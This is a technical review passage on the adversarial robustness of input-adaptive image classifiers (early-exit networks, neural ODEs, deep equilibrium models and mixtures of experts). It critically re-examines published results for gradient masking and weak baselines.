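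Accuracy under a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness for networks without adversarial training. The attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line to the edge of the budget, and it fails where the loss curves, even if a damaging perturbation is close by. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with random noise had 54.2 percent accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.0 percent under PGD with the same budget. ResNet-50 and ConvNet-AIG might both have ended near zero under PGD too.

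Another problem is that the gates are random, so the gradient from one run can come from a different path than the one that produces the answer. If each of the 16 gates in ConvNet-AIG made its more likely choice 88 percent of the time, two runs on the same image would follow the same path only about 2 percent of the time. Veit and Belongie don't mention averaging gradients over several runs.

Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, designed an attack that takes the gates into account. They call the ordinary gradient "lagged", because it describes the path before a step of the attack, which may not be the path after it. Let h be the features entering a block, H(h) the features leaving it if it runs, and o the gate. The block outputs oH(h) + (1 − o)h, and its gradient with respect to the image x is

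$$o\,\frac{\partial H(h)}{\partial x}+(1-o)\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\,\big(H(h)-h\big)$$

Standard attacks drop the last term because a hard gate has no useful gradient. Tao and colleagues restore it by replacing the gate with a sigmoid of its raw score. The term is largest where the gate is close to switching and the block changes the features a lot, which is where switching does the most damage. They smoothed the gate on both the forward and backward passes because this worked better, whereas Athalye and colleagues found the opposite with thermometer encoding. They report that the attack clearly outperformed the same method without the gate term on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attackers can also use the gates to increase computation, as Pan and colleagues did when they made a layer-skipping network run almost all its layers.

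### Haque and Yang's comparison of dynamic and static networks

Haque and Yang set out to compare dynamic networks with static ones in general, but all their dynamic networks are early-exit versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about layer skipping, and the "designs" they compare are exit positions. They asked whether perturbations transfer between static and dynamic networks, and whether the perturbations slow the dynamic ones. They also asked which exit positions help against attacks computed on a static network, and which help against their own Early Attack.

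In the transfer experiments, the attacker has no access to the target's internals. The attacker collects the labels the target assigns to half of the held-out images and to noisy and brightened copies of them, then trains a substitute network on these labels. The substitute is static if the target is dynamic, and vice versa. The attacker then uses the one-step attack or PGD on the substitute to perturb images, and tries them on the target. Haque and Yang give the success rates only in charts.

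Perturbations transferred better from dynamic networks to static ones than the other way round, but this comparison changes both the attacker's network and the target. More than 70 percent of the PGD perturbations from dynamic substitutes came from the first three exits, and perturbations that fool such shallow classifiers may transfer well to any target. A fairer test would attack a static and a dynamic target with perturbations from the same substitute.

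Haque and Yang found that attacking the final output of the static network also changed the label at the first exit for more than 77 percent of examples. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the first exit of VGG-16 resisted more than 45 percent of the perturbations on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 has its first exit after two layers, earlier than the other networks. Haque and Yang recommend placing the first exit early, but they compared different architectures, not different exit positions within one architecture. On CIFAR-100, the first exit of each of the three networks resisted fewer than 30 percent of the perturbations.

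Haque and Yang also recommend placing exits close together, but this has the same weakness. VGG-16 and MobileNet resisted the Early Attack fairly well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the attack succeeded on 86 and 97 percent of images. They attribute the difference to the larger final layer that 100 classes require.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual block adds a correction to its input. If the corrections become smaller and more numerous, the features follow a smooth curve, which a differential equation can describe. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) has the form

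$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt}=f_\theta(z(t),t),\qquad z(0)=z_{\mathrm{in}},\qquad z_{\mathrm{out}}=z(T)$$

where z(t) is the feature vector at time t and f is a small network that determines how it moves. A numerical solver follows the curve from time 0 to T in steps, and each step evaluates f at least once, so the number of steps is effectively the network's depth.

The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes steps of a fixed size and is therefore static. An adaptive solver chooses the size as it goes. Dopri5, a common one, computes each step at two levels of accuracy and uses the difference to estimate the error, scaled so that 1 is the largest error it tolerates. The next step size is

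$$h_{\mathrm{new}}=h\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{err}}\right)^{1/5}$$

apart from a safety factor and limits on how fast it may change. If the error is 32, the solver rejects the step and tries again with half the size. If the error is 1/32, it accepts the step and doubles the next one. Inputs whose curves bend sharply therefore take more steps. An attack changes the steps too. In one experiment by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, the solver took three steps after one iteration of PGD and four after 1,000 iterations.

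The idea that neural ODEs are naturally robust goes back to Yan and colleagues. They compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks of nearly equal parameter count, using only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with perturbations of up to 5/255, the neural ODE kept 43.0 percent accuracy under the one-step attack, compared with 13.7 percent for the convolutional network. After training with random noise, the figures under PGD were 27.2 and 14.0 percent. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they were 12.3 and 11.2 percent, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

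Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that two solutions of such an equation never cross. In one dimension, the curve from a perturbed input stays between the curves of its neighbours, so it can't stray far if those neighbours stay close together. But the neighbours can move apart. With dz/dt = 5z, for example, a gap of 0.01 at time 0 grows to 1.48 at time 1. In higher dimensions, a curve can also go around its neighbours. Yan and colleagues tried to limit such growth with a variant called TisODE, which penalises features that keep moving after time T. Accuracy under PGD on SVHN rose from 27.2 to 28.2 percent.

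Their experiments also provide little evidence about input-adaptive depth. They used Euler's method with a step of 0.1, so every image went through the same ten steps. They compared two static networks with the same number of parameters, one of which ran its middle block ten times and the other once.

### Adaptive steps and masked gradients

Huang and colleagues designed a neural ODE with a stability guarantee and then showed in the same paper that its apparent robustness was mostly an illusion. Their block tracks two sets of features, x and z, whose weights mirror each other:

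$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sigma(Wx-\gamma z),\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(-W^\top z-\gamma x)$$

Without the activation function σ and the small damping γ, these equations describe a rotation, which preserves distances, so a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. The theorem for the full block guarantees that a sufficiently small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the solver runs, but it doesn't establish whether a change of 8/255 is small enough.

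SONet consists entirely of these blocks, and SOBlock is a ten-layer residual network that uses one in place of its first layer. Both were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table compares them with an ordinary ten-layer residual network trained with TRADES. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack uses the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy, and SPSA uses no gradients from the network.

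| Network | Standard accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network, TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20-step PGD, SOBlock seemed to beat adversarial training by 17 points without reducing standard accuracy as adversarial training does. However, the CW attack succeeded on every image. SPSA was far more effective than PGD against both new networks but far less effective than PGD against the TRADES network. SPSA's advantage on the new networks is a classic sign of gradient masking.

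To find the cause, Huang and colleagues changed the solver in a larger version of SOBlock. Accuracy under PGD was 0 percent with either of two fixed-step solvers and between 58 and 71 percent with three adaptive ones. A plain neural ODE showed the same pattern, with 0 percent for fixed steps and up to 42.69 percent for adaptive ones. With the adaptive solver Dopri5, loosening the error tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 raised SOBlock's accuracy from 63.87 to 71.20 percent. They conclude that a loose tolerance lets the steps shift during the attack, which disturbs the gradients that PGD follows.

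The fixed-step solvers may have been too coarse. They took steps of size 1, and a single Euler step of that size can stretch a rotation by a factor of 1.41, which destroys the stability that the theorem guarantees. This doesn't affect the CW and SPSA results, because those attacks were run on the adaptive versions. But the CW result complicates the explanation, because CW also follows gradients through the adaptive solver. Those gradients are evidently usable with a different loss, so cross-entropy must be part of the problem.

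Despite these results, *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) cites evidence that neural ODEs are inherently more robust than residual networks. It also cites a proposal to improve robustness by using different solver tolerances in training and testing. Anyone who tries the proposal should check the gains with CW and a gradient-free attack, because the tolerance setting inflated SOBlock's score.

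### Training neural ODEs to be stable

Later designs train the equation to pull perturbed features back towards the clean ones. SODEF, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), makes the features of each clean image a stable resting point, so nearby features move towards it. On handwritten digits, it kept 45.25 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 1.56 percent for a plain neural ODE.

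SODEF's most important result used an adversarially trained static network to extract the features. Adding SODEF appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.69 to 57.76 percent. Croce, Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) and measured robust accuracy of 52.2 percent with SODEF and 53.9 percent without it. SODEF also doubled the time per image.

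The original evaluation included perturbations transferred from the static network, but it computed them with AutoAttack, which returns the clean image when it fails, so most of the transferred images weren't perturbed. In the retest, transferring AutoAttack's images left 60.9 percent accuracy. Auto-PGD, which kept raising the loss for 100 steps on every image, gave the 52.2 percent. The 1.7-point deficit is about one standard error for 1,000 images, so it is safer to say that SODEF didn't help than that it did harm.

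Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that earlier methods stabilised the wrong regions. A resting point attracts every feature vector within a certain region, but a separate classifier decides which vectors belong to which class, and the two sets of boundaries need not match. Their network, Zubov-Net, uses the same function for both. For each class, it learns a function W that is 0 at the class's resting point and rises to 1 at the edge of the region it attracts. Training penalises violations of Zubov's equation,

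$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\Phi\,(1-W)$$

where Φ is positive away from the resting point, so W must fall as the features move. Another term in the loss pushes the regions of different classes apart. Luo and colleagues report better accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks on four image datasets, and further gains from adversarial training.

Other recent methods limit how fast perturbations grow. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) encourages neighbouring curves to move closer together. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) measures the growth rate directly. If G is the largest factor by which a small perturbation can grow between time 0 and T, the exponent is (ln G)/T, which is 5 for the equation dz/dt = 5z. The exponent should be large near decision boundaries, where the network has to send similar inputs to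 different classes. Suppressing it during training, as the method does, is a reasonable way to reduce sensitivity. However, the exponent only describes growth near a given input, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move well beyond the point where a linear approximation holds.

### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The output z* solves

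$$z^*=f_\theta(z^*;x)$$

where x is the input, which enters the layer afresh at every iteration. A solver stops when the two sides are close enough or when it reaches a limit on iterations.

A simple case with one-dimensional features shows why some inputs take longer. Near the solution, each plain iteration multiplies the remaining error by s, the slope of f with respect to z, which depends on the input. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 10 iterations if s is 0.5 and 66 if it is 0.9. (Better solvers need fewer.) The slope also determines the sensitivity to the input:

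$$\frac{dz^*}{dx}=\frac{1}{1-s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The model doubles the layer's own sensitivity at s = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at s = 0.9. In this example, the inputs that take the most computation are also the easiest to attack.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* that equilibrium models have no natural protection against adversarial examples. PGD reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.53 percent to zero. Researchers had expected equilibrium models to be robust because the solution attracts nearby states, but an attacker changes the input x, which moves the solution itself.

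They then trained such models adversarially and found that standard attacks can make them look much more robust than they are. The usual method computes the gradient by differentiating the equation at its solution, which ignores the path the solver took. The table shows the results under better attacks. "Unrolled" means that training got its gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a few extra iterations of the layer.

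| Adversarially trained model | Standard accuracy | PGD on the final state | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 iterations, exact gradient | 78.24% | 79.97% | 5.95% |
| 50 iterations, exact gradient, answer from an early state | 86.98% | 75.25% | 12.44% |
| 8 iterations, unrolled gradient, average of all states | 79.67% | 51.52% | 47.12% |

The first model was more accurate under attack than without it. The solver was still far from a solution after eight iterations, and the gradient formula is valid only at a solution, so PGD was using a wrong gradient. Switching to an unrolled gradient reduced accuracy to 37.07 percent, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 5.95 percent.

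The second model took its answer from an intermediate state of the solver, while PGD attacked the final one. This is the same mismatch as attacking the wrong exit. Yang and colleagues fixed it by estimating gradients at the intermediate states as well. The third model held up much better, and they compared it and a larger version with static networks of equal size:

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
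|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium models as competitive with the static networks or slightly more robust, which holds for the larger model under AutoAttack. But the lower of each model's two accuracies under attack is the tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy, and by that measure the equilibrium models are 1.4 and 0.5 points behind. Their standard accuracy is also lower, by 2.9 and 4.9 points. Ten-step PGD was stronger than AutoAttack on both equilibrium models, which suggests that the gradients still made AutoAttack less effective.

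Depth probably varied little in these models. The solver was limited to eight iterations and had an error of about 4 percent when it stopped, so most images may well have used all eight. The comparison is therefore mainly between models that repeat one layer and models that stack different ones.

In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023), Yang, Li and colleagues trained on randomly chosen intermediate states and adjusted the input as the solver ran to make the predictions more confident. They report higher robust accuracy than strong static networks. Several of the defences retested by Croce and colleagues also adjusted the input at inference, and none of the nine in that study was clearly better than a static defence.

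A newer design could make equilibrium models easier to test. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) makes the solver's iterations reversible, so the gradient follows the path the solver took and is exact even if the solver stops early. An attacker could then use PGD on such a model without first repairing its gradients.

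## Mixtures of experts in image classifiers

A mixture of experts runs the same number of layers for every input but changes which weights those layers use. If Bubeck and Sellke's bound predicts robustness in practice, the extra stored weights should make mixtures more robust with little extra computation. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, using experts of very different sizes and equally varied static networks for comparison.

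### V-MoE against a static vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer exchanges information between the tokens and then applies a small "feedforward" network to every token separately. Puigcerver and colleagues studied V-MoE, which replaces the feedforward network in every second layer with 32 experts and a router that sends each token to two of them. A photograph of 384 by 384 pixels has 144 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The routers choose experts separately for each patch, so they make 864 routing choices across the six expert layers.

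They pre-trained V-MoE on a private Google collection of photographs, JFT-300M, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They did the same with an ordinary ViT and with a larger one:

| | ViT | V-MoE, 32 experts | Larger ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 102.1 million | 980.6 million | 193.6 million |
| Active parameters | 102.1 million | 130.6 million | 193.6 million |
| Operations per image | 8.9 billion | 12.4 billion | 17.9 billion |
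| Error on clean ImageNet images | 19.3% | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Puigcerver and colleagues say V-MoE and the smaller ViT need the same amount of computation, but V-MoE needs 39 percent more operations, mainly because each token passes through two experts instead of one feedforward network. The closest match in the table is between the standard accuracies of V-MoE and the larger ViT.

Under 40-step PGD, V-MoE made fewer errors than the smaller ViT over a wide range of perturbation budgets. Puigcerver and colleagues then fine-tuned both networks adversarially with a budget of 8/255, twice the conventional limit for ImageNet. The error on clean images rose to 51.7 percent for ViT and 49.8 percent for V-MoE, and V-MoE still made fewer errors under attack. Puigcerver and colleagues report the errors under attack only as curves.

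V-MoE was already ahead on clean images, by 1.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 after adversarial fine-tuning. A more accurate classifier should also keep some lead under attack, so the important question is whether the lead grows. The larger ViT has a clean error 0.6 points lower than V-MoE's and roughly the same errors under attack. A static network of similar standard accuracy is therefore about as robust, and V-MoE's advantage is that it uses 31 percent fewer operations. This comparison covers only ordinary fine-tuning, because Puigcerver and colleagues didn't adversarially fine-tune the larger ViT.

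They also varied the number of experts from 2 to 32 while still using two per token, which leaves the number of active parameters almost unchanged. On JFT-300M, robustness improved up to 16 experts. On ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, even though going from 4 to 32 experts raises the total parameter count from 187 million to 981 million and lowers Bubeck and Sellke's floor by a factor of 2.3.

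The PGD attack was weaker than one might expect from 40 steps. Each step moved a pixel by a fortieth of the budget, so a pixel reached the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. If the sign reversed in 10 of the 40 steps, the pixel moved only half that distance. A router that switches experts during the attack could cause such reversals, which would make V-MoE look more robust than it is. Puigcerver and colleagues repeated the test with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and found the same ranking. With a budget of 0.001 on JFT-300M, the share of wrong top predictions for the smaller ViT rose only from 74.4 to 75.7 percent. This removes the concern about step size, but Auto-PGD still follows gradients only through the experts currently running. The researchers did not try a smoothed or frozen router.

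### How attacks change the routing

Puigcerver and colleagues compared each token's two experts before and after an attack to measure how much the routing changed. A token scores 0 if it keeps both experts, 2/3 if it swaps one and 1 if it swaps both. In one early layer, the average score peaked at about 0.2 under PGD and 0.5 under Auto-PGD. An average of 0.5 would result if three quarters of the tokens swapped one expert and the rest kept both. Adversarial fine-tuning generally made the routing steadier.

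Puigcerver and colleagues attribute V-MoE's robustness despite these changes to agreement between experts near the router's boundaries, but this explanation may not go far enough. If 4 experts do as well as 32 on ImageNet under attack, many of the 32 are probably interchangeable, so switching between them does little harm.

An attacker could also try to overload an expert. Each expert in V-MoE can process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, and the network may skip the rest. Training penalises uneven use of the experts, so Puigcerver and colleagues added the same penalties to the loss that the attack maximises. This did not make the attack significantly more effective. However, they kept the penalties at their training weight of 0.005, so the attack was only weakly directed at unbalancing the experts.

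Routing has a better theoretical case as a filter against random noise. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares linear mixtures of experts with dense linear models that have the same total number of parameters. The input is divided into blocks of features, all of which contain noise, but only one block carries the signal for any given input. Suppose there are four blocks with one feature each, and each block is equally likely to carry the signal. The signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the true weight is 1 everywhere. The best expert for a block uses the weight 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.2. A dense model has to read all four blocks because any of them may carry the signal. Its best weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and its error is 0.5, partly because of noise in the three irrelevant blocks.

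That advantage depends on correct routing, which an attacker can prevent. If the attacker adds a strong false signal to an irrelevant block, the router picks that block's expert, which ignores the true signal. Sun and colleagues show that a dense model can then do better, since it still uses the true signal.

Their largest experiment used random noise instead of attacks. A V-MoE and a static ViT had almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet images (84.82 and 84.33 percent), but under heavy Gaussian noise the V-MoE scored 59.65 percent and the ViT 46.57 percent. The V-MoE used 37 percent as many active parameters as the ViT. However, it also received larger images (384 by 384 pixels, against 224 by 224) and was trained with a different recipe, so routing may not explain the whole 13-point gap.

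### AdvMoE: splitting one network into experts

Chen and colleagues divided an existing network into experts instead of adding weights as V-MoE does. A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each with its own filters. Their default design splits each layer's channels evenly between two experts, and a router picks one of them for the whole image. The choices in successive layers form a pathway, so ten layers allow 1,024 pathways. Halving both the incoming and the outgoing channels leaves about a quarter of a layer's weights active, so a ResNet-18 needs 0.15 billion operations per image instead of 0.54 billion.

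The original dense network therefore has the same total number of parameters as the mixture, apart from the small routers, and the small dense network has roughly as many active parameters as one pathway. The match in operations is less close, since with the wider WRN-28-10 the mixture needs 1.75 billion operations and the small dense network needs 1.31 billion.

After ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, the ResNet-18 mixture had 45.57 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, compared with 48.12 percent for the small dense network. Chen and colleagues trained the routers and the experts separately to see which caused the lower accuracy.

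They started with a mixture trained on clean images and adversarially trained only its routers, which raised robust accuracy from 0 to 37.64 percent. They then sorted the 10,000 test images by whether the attack had changed any routing choice and whether it had produced a wrong label:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All routing choices unchanged | 31.74% | 44.53% |
| Some routing choices changed | 5.90% | 17.83% |

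(Chen and colleagues report the first entry, the first row's total of 76.27 percent, and the overall robust accuracy. The other entries follow by subtraction.) Over 70 percent of the errors occurred without any change in routing. A steady router is not enough, because the attacker can still fool the pathway that receives the image.

The jump from 0 to 37.64 percent is suspicious because nobody had trained the experts to resist attacks. Choosing channels carefully does help, since a fixed selection from the dense network, learned for robustness, reached 20.04 percent. But hard routing may have interfered with PGD and produced some of the remaining 17.6 points, as it did in the mixture that Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained on clean images. An attack with frozen routing would show how much of the gain is real.

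Next, Chen and colleagues adversarially trained the experts as well, starting from the network with the trained routers. Robust accuracy rose further, but attacks changed the routing more often, presumably because the routers had adapted to the old experts' features and the new experts produced different ones.

Their method, AdvMoE, therefore trains the routers and the experts in turn. With φ for the routers' weights and ψ for those of the rest of the network, it aims to solve

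$$\min_{\psi}\ L\big(\psi,\phi^*(\psi)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*(\psi)=\arg\min_{\phi}\ L(\psi,\phi)$$

where L is the TRADES loss, including its search for the worst perturbation. Each training iteration has two steps:

1. Draw a batch of images, perturb them with PGD against the current network, and update only the routers.
2. Draw a different batch, perturb it with a new PGD attack, and update only the experts.

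Both levels of the formula minimise the same loss. Finding the best routers for every possible set of experts, and then the best experts, therefore leads to the same optimum as minimising over both at once, which is what ordinary adversarial training tries to do. Any improvement must come from how training approaches a solution rather than from a new objective. Alternation may help because each part always trains against a fixed version of the other, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

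### AdvMoE's margin over the dense network

Chen and colleagues claim an improvement of 1 to 4 points in robust accuracy over the original dense network. That range comes from 50-step PGD. The margins under AutoAttack are much smaller, as their CIFAR-10 results show (averages of three training runs):

| Network | PGD steps in training | Dense, PGD | AdvMoE, PGD | Margin | Dense, AutoAttack | AdvMoE, AutoAttack | Margin |
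|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 50.13% | 51.83% | 1.70 | 44.72% | 45.13% | 0.41 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2 | 51.75% | 55.73% | 3.98 | 45.13% | 45.89% | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 50.97% | 52.22% | 1.25 | 46.29% | 46.44% | 0.15 |
| WRN-28-10 | 10 | 52.35% | 56.13% | 3.78 | 46.49% | 46.73% | 0.24 |

Training used two PGD steps by default. With ten steps, which make the training attack stronger, the margins under AutoAttack shrink to 0.15 and 0.24 points. The 0.15-point margin is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs of the dense ResNet-18.

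Accuracy also falls more for the mixtures than for the dense network when AutoAttack replaces PGD. In the second row, the dense network loses 6.6 points and AdvMoE loses 9.8. Hard routing may have made PGD less effective here too. A test designed for the routers might lower AdvMoE's figures further, but Chen and colleagues didn't run one.

With ResNet-18, AdvMoE is less accurate on clean images than the dense network, at 80.15 against 82.99 percent, which complicates the comparison. The dense network might gain as much robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy if it were trained with a heavier TRADES penalty. This objection doesn't apply to WRN-28-10, where AdvMoE is also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 84.32 against 83.54 percent.

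Under AutoAttack, AdvMoE outperforms the small dense network, which has about the same number of active parameters, by 2.89 points with ResNet-18 and 1.75 with WRN-28-10. So it appears to be more robust than a dense network at equal active parameters. At equal total parameters, it roughly ties with the dense network while using about a third of the operations or less.

In some settings AdvMoE is less robust than the dense network even under PGD:

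| Setting | Dense | AdvMoE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 44.52% | 39.97% | −4.55 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 44.64% | 43.32% | −1.32 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.37% | 21.21% | −1.16 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, experts with a fifth of the channels | 50.13% | 49.18% | −0.95 |

The first three are among the twelve combinations of network and dataset in the main experiments. AdvMoE works best on wide networks, and its worst result is on DenseNet, the network that uses the least computation. Experts cut from a small network may be too small for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training also fails on small static networks.

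Adding experts doesn't solve this problem. With eight or more experts that each had less than half of the channels, AdvMoE did much worse than the dense ResNet-18. Using ten experts reduced its robustness even when each had 80 percent of the channels, perhaps because the routers had to handle so many pathways.

Chen and colleagues also tried AdvMoE on a small vision transformer with experts, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues criticise the method for working only on convolutional networks. On the transformer, AdvMoE reached 45.93 percent accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 44.63 percent for ordinary adversarial training, and standard accuracy hardly changed. The experiment has no static baseline, so it supports the training method but not the use of experts.

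### One expert layer near the end of a ResNet

AdvMoE puts routers throughout the network, but Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Experts* that a single expert layer near the end can work better than several. They replaced blocks or single convolutional layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with sets of experts, each as large as the part it replaced, and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. If the router picks one expert, the network uses about as many parameters and operations per image as the original ResNet, though every added expert increases its total parameters. The best configurations used two experts per image, however, so they ran an extra block that the baseline didn't have.

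Mixtures trained on clean images gained little or no robustness. With adversarial training, the best mixtures were more robust than the original ResNet to 20-step PGD and Auto-PGD, without losing standard accuracy. Replacing only the last residual block of ResNet-18 with an expert layer worked best, and adding a second expert layer did not consistently help. The position and number of expert layers mattered more than the design of the router.

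Ordinary adversarial training was enough here, although it had failed for Chen and colleagues. One likely reason is that a single late router gives the attacker far fewer routing choices to manipulate. All the layers before it are static, and its experts are complete blocks instead of thin slices of a layer.

Pavlitska and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-18 with up to 32 experts per layer. Robust accuracy increased with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined. They suggest that it declined because each expert received too few images to train well. With perfectly balanced routing, each of 32 experts would see about 1,560 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, or about 16 per class.

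They give the largest of these networks as having 2.7 × 10⁷ parameters, about 23 times more than ResNet-18, but the exponent should be 8. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, so 27 million would be only 2.4 times as many. Its last two blocks contain 8.4 million parameters, and storing 32 versions of both adds about 260 million, for a total of 271 million, which is 24 times the original, or 23 times more. The total also implies that this network had two expert layers, because 32 experts in the last block alone would give only about 158 million parameters. The version with eight experts per layer has about 70 million parameters and was more robust than the one with 271 million.

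### Routing collapse and robust single experts

Large mixtures often fail to use all their experts. At the start of training, random differences lead the router to select some experts more often than others. These experts receive more images and improve faster, so the router selects them even more often, while the others hardly learn. Researchers call it routing collapse when the router sends nearly everything to a few experts. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* attributes the problem to the router getting gradients only from the experts it selects, which means it learns little about the rest.

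Designers try to prevent collapse with a balancing penalty. Puigcerver and colleagues add up the router's weights for each expert over a batch and penalise

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the sums}}{\text{mean of the sums}}\right)^2$$

With two experts, the penalty is 0 for a 50–50 split and 0.64 for a 90–10 split. This penalty isn't sufficient alone. If a router gives the first expert a weight of 51 percent and the second 49 percent on every token, the penalty is close to zero, but a router limited to one expert per token would always select the first. A second penalty therefore uses each expert's chance of being selected.

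Pavlitska and colleagues compared two other penalties. The "entropy loss", which rewards using the experts equally on average over a batch, kept several experts active during adversarial training. The "switch loss" did not prevent collapse.

Pavlitska and colleagues also switched off the router and sent every test image through one fixed expert. In three of five networks trained adversarially with the switch loss, some fixed experts were more robust than the complete mixture. The best had about 25 percent accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points above the original ResNet-18. They suggest that collapse in these networks concentrated the adversarial training on a few experts, making them more robust. With the entropy loss, no single expert matched the complete mixture on clean images.

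A network with one fixed expert is static and no larger than the original ResNet-18. The most robust classifier in this comparison is therefore a static network, a by-product of training a mixture, and letting the router choose the expert reduced robustness. The result depends on recomputing the attack for each fixed expert, which the paper doesn't mention, because perturbations computed on the complete mixture would be less effective against a single expert.

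The baseline was also weak. If 25 percent is 7.5 points above it, the original ResNet-18 had about 17.5 percent accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 reached 27.23 percent on CIFAR-100 under 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Pavlitska and colleagues don't state their budget, but if it was the same, better adversarial training of a static network would have raised accuracy more than the best expert did.

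### Training routers to be consistent

Instead of balancing the experts alone, a penalty can also discourage the router from changing its mind. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, make two randomly altered copies of each training image and match up their patches. If r(x) is the router's list of probabilities for a patch, the penalty is

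$$\|S-I\|^2,\qquad S=C\sum_x r\big(x^{(1)}\big)\,r\big(x^{(2)}\big)^{\top}$$

where the superscripts mark the two copies, I is the identity matrix and C is a scaling constant. Each entry of S measures how often one expert gets the first copy while another, or the same one, gets the second.

With two experts and a suitable C, the penalty is zero if the router gives each patch entirely to one expert, uses both experts equally and always picks the same expert for both copies of a patch. If a tenth of the patches switch experts, equally in both directions, the diagonal entries fall to 0.9, the others rise to 0.1 and the penalty is 0.04. A router that gives both experts 50 percent on every patch has a penalty of 1, and one that sends every patch to the same expert has a penalty of 2. A single term therefore encourages consistent routing and discourages both uncertain routing and collapse onto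 one expert.

Kada and colleagues trained a small V-MoE with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the share of patches that kept their top expert after an image was altered rose from 63.04 to 75.78 percent. (They label these figures as change rates in their slides, but their conclusion that the router became steadier fits only if the figures measure patches that kept their expert.) The ImageNet accuracy of the version with one expert per patch rose from 75.23 to 75.92 percent, slightly above the 75.84 percent of an unpenalised version with two.

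These networks differ only in the penalty, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect on the router. But the altered images came from ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, and the only other test added Gaussian noise. Neither test used perturbations optimised to switch the router. Chen and colleagues' table also shows that most successful attacks can leave the routing unchanged, so a consistent router would not stop them.

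Evidence from language models, where mixtures are most common, is also mixed. *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared mixtures with dense models of similar active size on deliberately difficult questions. The mixtures led by two to three points, more than on ordinary questions. But they had far more total parameters, and in two of the three model pairs they removed a smaller share of the errors on difficult questions than on ordinary ones. Training routers and experts alternately, as AdvMoE does, brought no benefit. When Tran Huu and colleagues made routing continuous, their model improved about as much on clean text as on attacked text, which suggests a general improvement more than a specific gain in robustness. Routing is also unstable in current models. In *CertMoE*'s experiments, perturbing the input changed the chosen experts for more than half of the tokens in two such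 models. On one dataset, standard attacks disproved over 30 percent of the robustness certificates from methods that ignore routing.

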